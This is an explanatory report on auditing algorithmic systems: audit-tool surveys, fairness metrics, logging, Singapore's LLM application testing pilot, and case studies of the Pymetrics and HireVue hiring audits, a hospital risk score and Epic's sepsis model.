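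The researchers began in August 2022 with 148 tools drawn from academic papers, news articles, government reports and their own experience. By October they had added 181 more by searching Google and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They had added another 61 by September 2023, when they stopped collecting, for a total of 390. They grouped the tools by purpose, revised the groups as they found new examples, and ended up with seven stages of an audit.

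| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms to investigate | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Standards | Decide what to measure a system against | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use data or models through a channel the operator controls | 12 | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the operator | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
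| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | 116 | Fairlearn |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 | Google's Facets, which displays datasets |
| Advocacy | Campaign or take legal action over the results | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

These numbers add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. A summary table in the same paper has slightly higher counts for most stages, but the pattern is the same.

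The largest group consists of 184 tools for standards, only 8% of which include code or data. Seventy-five are statements of principle or similar documents, and 41 are checklists or other forms of self-assessment. Of the tools for performance analysis, 63 deal with accuracy or safety, 33 with explaining a model and 27 with fairness. Only two support qualitative analysis.

Ojewale and colleagues conclude that the field has many tools for evaluation but few for finding harms, communicating results or securing change. They report six times as many tools in the evaluation stages as in those three, a ratio that holds if evaluation includes standards, transparency and data collection (354 tools against 58). Performance analysis tools alone outnumber those in the three stages by two to one. The researchers also searched hardest in the categories where they had found least, so the real imbalance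 may be larger. But they searched in English, and they already knew more than half of their first 148 tools from their own work.

### What auditors said they lacked

The researchers also held 27 interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and consulting firms. They recruited mainly through their own contacts, and 22 of the interviews were with people in North America. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which problems auditors face than of how common each problem is.

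Difficulty getting data was one of the most frequent complaints. An auditor from a civil society group said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data." Companies built three-quarters of the tools for transparency infrastructure, and auditors distrusted channels that the audited company could restrict, charge for or close. They cited Twitter and Reddit, which had both begun charging for automated access to their data. Some companies ask auditors to explain their purpose before granting access, which gives those companies a chance to prepare.

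Collecting data from outside avoids that problem but creates others. A journalist said that programs for copying web pages break constantly and need a lot of upkeep. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that volunteers had donated. American auditors also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that might make it a crime to break a website's terms of service. The journalist still preferred to work from outside, because "inside access can actually be a trap" that narrows what an auditor sees, and because a system's outputs are what affect people. That approach suits a public website but would reveal little about the invented benefits office, whose decisions outsiders cannot observe.

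Once auditors have data, they spend much of their time making sense of it. One government auditor put 90% of the work into figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. The researchers found no tool for this task among the 390.

Auditors also doubted some popular methods. SHAP, the most copied performance analysis tool on GitHub, divides a model's prediction among its inputs to estimate how much each one contributed. Critics argue that people easily misuse the results, for example to judge whether a decision was fair, yet official guidance often recommends such tools. Many auditors built their own software instead. One auditor who worked inside an organisation also wanted their team to own the testing system so that colleagues could not take their questions to a friendlier evaluator.

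An earlier survey of 152 people who work on audits or close to them found the same reliance on home-made methods (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 2022). Only 7% said their audit process uses a standardised framework and set of tools. Asked about ready-made tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, 38% said they used none, which Ojewale and colleagues restate as 62% who used existing tools. Only 56 of the 152 had taken part in an audit, so the 7% and 38% figures are probably based on answers from a few dozen people.

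### One table of decisions in Fairlearn

Fairlearn is a free code library that compares a system's results across groups. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its software treats claimants alike by sex and age. The auditor gives Fairlearn a table that lists, for each claim, whether inspectors recorded it as faulty, whether the software flagged it, and the claimant's sex and age group. She chooses which rates to calculate and which columns to group by. Fairlearn calculates each rate for each group, along with the largest difference and the lowest ratio between groups.

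The table below shows what she might get for 400 claims, 100 from each group.

| Group | Recorded as faulty | Flagged | Flagged and faulty | Selection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 10 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 16.7% |
| Older women | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10% | 5.6% |
| Younger men | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10% | 5.6% |
| Older men | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20% | 6.3% |

If she compares selection rates by sex alone, she finds no gap, because the software flags 15% of women and 15% of men. It also flags 15% of both younger and older claimants. The gap appears only when she groups claimants by sex and age together. The lowest ratio is then 0.5, and younger women and older men seem to be equally badly off.

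Inspectors recorded twice as many faults among older men as in any other group. The software rarely flags a correct claim from an older man, but its false positives include one in six correct claims from younger women. An auditor who cares about needless investigations would focus on the younger women, while one who thinks every group should face equal scrutiny would worry about the older men too. Reid Blackman, head of the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that "you can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time," so someone has to make an ethical choice between them.

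The auditor also has to decide how large a gap is tolerable and whether it could be due to chance. With five fewer false alarms, the younger women's rate would drop from 16.7% to 11.1%. Fairlearn cannot detect uneven inspections like those in the two districts.

Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 do similar calculations. Several of these libraries also include methods for reducing a gap, such as setting a separate threshold for each group. In the benefits office, that would mean treating a man and a woman with the same score differently, which may be illegal.

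### Keeping records after launch

The auditor can repeat the comparison every month only if the system logs each decision as it happens. Internal auditors use the term *continuous auditing* for automated checks that run throughout the year, in place of occasional inspections.

Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, checked whether developers keep the records that such audits need. They chose 85 projects on GitHub that use at least one library for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. They extracted 2,937 logging statements (lines of code that write to a log) and classified a random sample of 340.

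| What the statement records | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages | 249 | 73.2% |
| Settings of the training process | 48 | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| The model's learned weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the statements recorded a fairness measure, even though every project had a developer interested enough to install one of these libraries. Of the 5,733 calls the projects' code made to the libraries, only 118 were for fairness, while 5,120 were for privacy. However, public code probably shows more about how people train models than about how organisations run them, since a bank, for example, may log every live decision in a system that researchers cannot see.

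Foalem and colleagues propose that developers log fairness scores, privacy settings and the influence of each input alongside the usual performance figures. They emailed 2,735 developers to test their ideas and received 22 replies, too few to show whether the proposal is practical. One developer said that current logging did not support responsible AI at all "because the top-down commitment is missing".

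A monthly fairness score would be of limited use to the benefits office's auditor, because she could not recalculate it for a different group or threshold. She would learn more from a log of each claim's score, the model version and threshold at the time, the inspector's decision and the final result. She could calculate selection rates from this log immediately, but she would have to wait for inspections to finish before calculating false positive rates, and claims that nobody inspected would still have no result.

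### Testing products built on language models

Fairlearn needs a column of decisions to count, but a chatbot produces text, so someone has to judge each answer first. Open evaluation frameworks organise this work. In Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, a tester supplies a set of questions, a procedure for running the model on them and a scorer that grades the answers. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government agency IMDA, offers a toolkit called Moonshot for language models and an older one, AI Verify, for conventional models.

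Most organisations that use a language model connect it to their own documents, databases and instructions, and any of these can cause a failure that a test of the model alone would miss. The AI Verify Foundation therefore organised a trial in which outside firms tested complete applications. The foundation recruited participants in February 2025 and the firms ran the tests in March and April, according to its *Global AI Assurance Pilot*.

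The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes 17 organisations and 16 testing firms from nine jurisdictions. Every application had to use at least one language model or similar model and be live or close to going live. The tester could not be the organisation that built or ran the application. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were available to a limited group and one was still in testing. The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and a program that summarises medical reports.

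Each organisation began by choosing the risks that mattered most to it. For example, a Malaysian customer service chatbot might offend religious or racial sensitivities, and a health chatbot might give harmful advice about alcohol. Measuring these risks took care because standard measures can be ambiguous. Testers often score whether an answer is "faithful" by comparing it with the documents it relies on. An answer passes one version of this test if the documents support it, and another if they merely don't contradict it, so an invented detail that the documents never mention fails the first and passes the second. A summary of a colonoscopy report might also score well overall but be useless because it omits the number of polyps.

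Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding suitable test data. Some used old records, which experts had to relabel, and others had a language model write realistic questions. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated many questions each might ask. Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, because deciding what to test had used up much of the time. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work.

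A few hundred test cases can reveal common failures but not rare ones. If an application passes 300 randomly chosen cases without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that number is too low. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is only 63% for 10,000 prompts. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. This correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main point, that testers should look for likely trouble spots instead of relying on the number of prompts.

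The trial's best example of tracing a fault through a system came from Changi General Hospital. Its application extracts facts from a patient's reports and then recommends follow-up care according to a medical guideline. The hospital had planned to compare the final output with an expert's answer. The testing firm SoftServe also compared the extracted facts with the expert's list, and ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. Testing only the final output could not show whether a wrong recommendation came from misapplying the guideline or from extracting the wrong facts, which a better guideline step would not fix.

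Human experts and language models each graded answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 projects. A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may share the blind spots of the model it is grading, especially if both come from the same family. Most testers who used a language model as a grader had people check a sample of its grades. The foundation recommends this, but says organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time testing will take.

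The organisers did not seek access to the test results, so the report can show how companies tested their applications but not how well the applications performed, whether any failed, or whether their owners fixed those that did. The rules also limited the trial to technical testing. Twelve of the 17 applications relied on a person to check or act on the output, but the trial did not set out to measure how well people did this. Compared with an end-to-end audit, the trial covered all of the software but little of the human use and none of the long-term outcomes.

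The work has continued on a larger scale in a permanent successor, which started on 7 July 2025 according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* gives companies methods for testing five risks before launch, up from four in the draft that accompanied the trial.

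On 18 May 2026 Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. Participants in the trial had asked for one, and several testing firms have expressed interest. However, the people surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked accreditation of auditors among the lowest of 13 possible regulatory measures. Accreditation could help buyers avoid incompetent testers, but it would not by itself require anyone to publish the findings.

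### Audit cards

A published audit result is hard to interpret if readers do not know who did the audit and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for this information, similar to a model card. An audit card states who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also gives the reasons for their choices, their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

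For the benefits office, a card might record that the auditor had the claims records but could not interview inspectors, that the office paid her fee, and that her findings no longer apply if the office changes its threshold. A reader would then know not to take her comparison of two districts as proof that inspectors had treated them alike.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which covers conflicts of interest and payment. No report stated when its findings would go out of date. The scores measure only how fully a report describes the work, so a poor evaluation could score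 well if its authors were open about its faults.

A card also depends on auditors telling the truth, and filling it in takes time that small teams may not have. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts and learned that other evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a newer format that combines such reporting with data from the tests and presents both differently to different kinds of reader.

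### Whether better tools would secure change

New reporting formats are beginning to fill the gap in audit communication, where Ojewale and colleagues found only two tools. Their claim about harms discovery needs some qualification, because that stage has 43 tools, about as many as data collection. But many of these are databases that record harm after it has happened, often from second-hand reports. The researchers found fewer tools that help auditors work with affected people to identify harms.

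The study's count of tools probably understates what auditors can use to press for change. An auditor can send findings to a newspaper, a lawyer or a member of parliament without special audit software. Auditors also use general software to collect data, and the most widely copied programs in the study are web and app automation tools that they have adapted. A small number of dedicated tools does not by itself show that auditors lack the means to do their work.

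The stronger evidence for the claim comes from what happens after audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before a system went into use. Software can't provide either of these, and Ojewale and colleagues recognise that many obstacles have nothing to do with tools. They call for legal protection for auditors, long-term funding and published audit reports with concrete demands.

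Publication is the hardest of these to get from a paying client. Of the survey respondents, 89% agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure, and 82% wanted the law to require at least some disclosure of audit results. Yet when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four provided any results. Several of the others said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing anything.

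## Pymetrics: a hiring system opened to outside auditors by its maker

Pymetrics, a New York company that screens job applicants, agreed in advance that its auditors could publish whatever they found. It signed a contract with Northeastern University in March 2020, and a team of computer scientists led by Christo Wilson examined its software that summer. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics. They contributed to the background and discussion but, according to the paper, did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

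### From twelve games to a recommendation

Applicants play twelve games based on psychological studies, in a web browser or an app. The software records how each person plays as 64 numerical features, and nobody wins or loses. To build a model for a particular job, Pymetrics asks the employer to have its best performers in that role, usually 50 to 100 people, play the same games. It then trains the model to distinguish them from a sample of past players chosen to resemble likely applicants. The model gives a high score to applicants who play like the top performers.

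Pymetrics typically labels applicants at or above the 70th percentile "Highly Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th "Recommended", and the rest "Not Recommended". The employer receives the high scorers and may filter them further before interviews.

Before releasing a model, Pymetrics tests it on a separate set of more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their sex and ethnicity. The company balances this set so that every group is the same size. It then applies the four-fifths rule, the American benchmark of 0.80 for the ratio between the lowest and highest groups' pass rates. It tests at both percentile cut-offs because a model can pass at one and fail at the other. Suppose 52% of white players and 46% of Black players reach the lower cut-off, a ratio of 0.88. If 33% and 25% reach the higher one, the ratio is 0.76, and the company has to look for a less biased combination of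 features. If it finds none, it asks the employer to reconsider who counts as a top performer, or abandons the model.

### The terms of the audit

Pymetrics and the auditors agreed that the audit would cover the company's claim that every model it releases passes this test. The auditors did not tell Pymetrics their specific questions or methods, except that they might use fake data.

The auditors spent a day with employees and received internal manuals, the source code and eight notebooks, the files in which Pymetrics's data scientists build a model step by step. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from completed work for clients, but only one of the seven included its data. Pymetrics drew five of the notebooks at random from recent projects. To prevent its code from leaking, the company required the auditors to work on a virtual computer it provided. At the end they watched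 an employee build and release a model, which confirmed that the code in use matched the code they had read. Beyond that, they assumed that the company had given them representative material.

Wilson's team took payment for the audit because they worried that a free one would set a precedent that only people with other funding could follow, and would exploit the graduate students involved. Pymetrics paid a grant to the university, and the auditors say all of it arrived before they delivered their findings. The *Sponsored Research Agreement* set the sum at $104,465 in three instalments, the last due within 30 days of a "Completion Date", so the contract alone did not guarantee full payment before the findings were delivered. Wilson also promised not to work for a competitor.

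The auditors could publish anything except the code, the data and the manuals. Pymetrics could read drafts and had 30 days to fix a problem before the auditors discussed it in public, but the auditors had the final say on the text. They posted the contract, the budget and the non-compete agreement online. At Pymetrics's request, they removed the section on how the company trains models from their report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). The conference paper gives a less detailed version of that section.

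### Five tests

| Question | What the auditors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths test as the company describes? | Read the source code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do models use sex or ethnicity as an input? | Checked which data the models train on | No, and there were no obvious proxies such as postcodes |
| Can a dishonest employer obtain a biased model? | Fed the code manipulated data on top performers | No attack succeeded |
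| Do safeguards catch mistakes or misconduct by staff? | Examined the release procedure | Yes, in the auditors' opinion, through manual review |
| Do assumptions about the data distort the test? | Filled in missing data by other methods and tested again | No substantive change |

The third test covered cases such as an employer having one person play the games 50 times and presenting the results as those of 50 employees. The code either removed the resulting bias or failed to find a model that passed.

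The answer to the fourth question depends on people, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it, and the system that runs the finished models did not repeat the test. The data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a colleague then reviewed the answers. The auditors considered this reasonable, though they did not plant an error to see if the colleague would notice.

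The fifth question arose because players sometimes skip games or parts of them. Pymetrics fills each gap with the median for all players, and the auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others. Men and women also played differently on 19 or 30 of the 64 features, depending on the statistical test, so a single median might misrepresent both. But when the auditors filled the gaps with more accurate methods, the model still met the benchmark at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. That range includes both of the company's usual cut-offs, but not the higher one needed by an employer who wants only the top tenth. The result also covers only one client's model, and Pymetrics had more than 600 active projects that year.

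The auditors could not directly check whether the players in the test set resembled the people who would apply for a given job. Pymetrics said it retested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover those checks.

### Whether the games predict job performance

The audit also excluded models customised for particular clients, compliance with privacy law, and combinations of sex and ethnicity. Pymetrics had wanted to explore these combinations, but American regulators did not require it, and choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might have exposed the company to a lawsuit.

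The audit's largest omission was that it did not test whether the games identify people who will do the job well. Tossing a coin for each applicant would pass the four-fifths test in the long run but would be useless to an employer. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) criticises fairness evaluations for assuming that the tool they examine works. Pymetrics required its models to reach a minimum accuracy, but this measured how well they distinguished an employer's top performers from other players, who did not include the employer's weaker staff. A model could therefore learn what sets the whole workforce apart from the public, such as habits that come with a certain education, and still look accurate.

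Wilson explained the omission in HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) by saying, "I'm not a cognitive scientist." Pymetrics had shown the auditors a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and they urged the company to publish the results. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, said in 2022 that a journal was reviewing a validation study.

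### HireVue's audit and how the company described it

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the author Cathy O'Neil, to audit an assessment for people early in their careers. The assessment uses interview answers and games to score candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The employer interviews the top-ranked candidates, rejects the lowest-ranked and has a person review the rest.

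ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) relies mainly on interviews and documents. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessment could fail, then discussed with HireVue which concerns were most pressing. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue says it provided everything the auditors requested. If so, the auditors chose to examine less than they could have.

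ORCAA's approach revealed a problem that nobody could have found by reading code alone. The software sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed by ethnicity, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know." HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which eliminated the difference in how often each group's videos went to a reviewer. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own statement that it had made this and other changes.

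ORCAA also concluded that the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but this agreement does not show that high scorers do well at work. HireVue paid another firm, Landers Workforce Science, to audit validity separately. Pymetrics had no published audit of validity.

The dispute began when HireVue (2021) announced the results. It quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited case "representative". ORCAA's report says the case is "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business and that this was "not a comprehensive audit". Several publications accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, that the announcement had specified which one, and that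 anyone could read the report. The announcement did name the case, but it also called the case representative, which the auditors had declined to do. According to VentureBeat, readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the report. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

### Audit-washing and the contract

In their paper on audit-washing for the German Marshall Fund, Goodman and Tréhu argue that an audit can mislead when the audited company chooses the question, the standard or what becomes public. Pymetrics could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent audit, and an employer might take this to mean that the games pick good workers.

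Wilson's team replies that cooperation produces evidence that outsiders can't get otherwise. Someone who only played the games could not have discovered that staff were able to release an untested model, nor tried to fool the training code with invented employees. Companies also need some reassurance before they let auditors in. O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason lawyers turn her down is that a company can no longer plausibly deny knowing about a problem it can't fix once an auditor has found it. Promising to protect source code and allowing 30 days for repairs makes it easier for a company to agree.

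The Northeastern contract deals best with the objection about publication, because Pymetrics could not suppress a bad result or stop the auditors from correcting a misleading press release. The confidentiality rules still keep some evidence from readers. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* calls the audit much more thorough than HireVue's but notes that it did not disclose bias figures for finished models, although the audit paper does chart them for one finished model.

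A company that pays early cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes the findings, but the auditing firm may still hope for another contract. Brookings points out that academics with other income conducted the more thorough of the two audits, while ORCAA depends on selling audits.

The contract does not resolve the objection that the company chose the question and the standard. The auditors agreed beforehand not to challenge the four-fifths rule or the categories it was applied to. Pymetrics took the rule from American regulators rather than inventing a lenient test, but an independent auditor might also have asked whether the scores predict performance equally well for every group. A careful reader can see from the published contract that nobody asked this. The auditors also could not have stopped a model from going into use. If Pymetrics had failed, they could have said so publicly and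 left its clients to react.

Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity certifies AI auditors, dismissed such reports as "a consulting gig" because the field has no independent standards. He has a stake in this, but Manheim, Martin and colleagues also argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that external audits need credible standards and that industry-led standards lack credibility.

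### What happened afterwards

The hiring software company Harver acquired Pymetrics in 2022. In June 2023, the auditing firm BABL AI reported on Pymetrics' models in *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which the city's new law on hiring tools required. HireVue commissioned audits under the same law. Wilson's team had hoped that more companies would volunteer, but their *Algorithm Audits* page lists no other collaborative audit.

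In a much larger study of Pymetrics published in 2026, researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities analysed more than 4 million applications to 156 employers that used its algorithms. Fortune (2026) reported that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. One of the researchers told Marketplace that the algorithm remains racially biased despite the company's efforts to prevent this.

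Wilson's team may still have read the code correctly. They confirmed that a model had to pass a test on a balanced set of past players before its release, while the new study measures outcomes for real applicants. Wilson's team warned in 2020 that the two populations might differ, but their audit did not cover the company's checks on real applicants, which should have caught such a difference.

HR Dive reports that the researchers also found that 10% of people who had applied for at least four jobs were rejected for all of them. If four employers each rejected half their applicants independently, about 6% of people who applied to all four would be rejected every time. The researchers say the actual rate is significantly higher than independent decisions would produce. Pymetrics tested each employer's model separately, so every model could pass even if the same people kept being rejected.

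## Two systems that hospitals bought: a patient-risk score and a sepsis alarm

Pymetrics let outside auditors read its source code, but they had no data on how well the people it recommended later did their jobs. Vendors that sell scoring software to hospitals usually keep the model's workings secret, but the hospitals have detailed records of what later happened to their patients. Researchers have used such records to find serious faults in two products sold to American hospitals: a score used to select patients for extra care and an alarm for sepsis.

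### A health score trained on costs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these products without naming it.

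They worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a yearly score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which list age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not receive race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for anyone above the 55th.

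The programme is for people with great health needs, but the manufacturer trained the model to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. This was a reasonable choice because sick people generally cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and one aim of the programme is to save money. Other companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar models the same way.

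The researchers had the model's inputs, its scores and a description of its label, and the hospital's records held diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. They could check how ill patients with the same score were without needing the model's parameters. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

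To estimate how many Black patients this excluded, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They compared the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The swaps raised Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

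The second number is probably higher than any real model could achieve, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them from the previous year's data.

### Why an accuracy test would have passed the score

An auditor who compared the model's predictions with its label would have found little wrong. A score is *calibrated* across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. This model's score was close to calibrated for cost but not calibrated for illness.

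| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The Society of Actuaries ran such a test in 2016. It evaluated the ten most widely used products, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

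The two results fit together because care for the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of distrust and of doctors treating Black patients differently. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one receives $10,000 of care and the other $8,200. A model that predicted cost perfectly would rank the first person as needier. More accurate cost predictions would therefore not have solved the problem, and removing race from the inputs had not solved it either. The fault resembles the one in the invented benefits office, where the records showed where inspectors had looked rather than where the faulty claims were.

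The hospital's doctors made the final decision on who joined the programme, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the researchers' test the difference could easily be due to chance. If the doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illness from each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

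### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" in the table are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
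| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of the three labels would be defensible, but the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another. A hospital that switched from costs to conditions would select sicker patients, but those patients would account for less of its future spending. Which matters more depends on the programme's purpose, so an auditor has to ask about that before testing the model.

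The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished their analysis. They had taken no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

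That was still an experiment when the study appeared, although the researchers had begun working unpaid with the company on a better label for a future version. The researchers could identify the problem using the hospital's data, but only the company could change the product that other hospitals were using, and no law or contract obliged it to respond.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies the electronic records for about 41% of the American inpatient market, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about patients who were likely to develop sepsis. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and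 Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model, but according to Healthcare Innovation (2021), nobody independent of Epic had validated it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the range of 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documentation.

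At a threshold of six, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it generated alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Most of the 843 patients the model caught had received antibiotics on time anyway, but 183 were treated late. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerted patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

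Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, not its calculations. He told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition he considered "imprecise and not the one that is clinically meaningful". His team had used clinical criteria for when sepsis began. As with the care programme, the vendor and its critics measured the model against different labels.

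### Alerts that follow the doctor

The other disagreement was about timing. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model uses that order as an input, and the patient's score crosses the threshold at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation that includes every score before 11:00 will credit the model with a warning 45 minutes in advance, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this *label leakage*.

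Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They looked for four signs that staff already suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one sign came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's performance three times, each time counting fewer of its scores.

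| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model on the same patients could therefore look very good or slightly worse than guessing. The first row includes scores from after sepsis had set in, when clinicians no longer need a prediction. The last row comes closest to measuring what hospitals buy an alarm for, which is to alert staff to something they do not yet know.

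Leakage does not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell less, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that Epic's model had relied partly on what doctors did.

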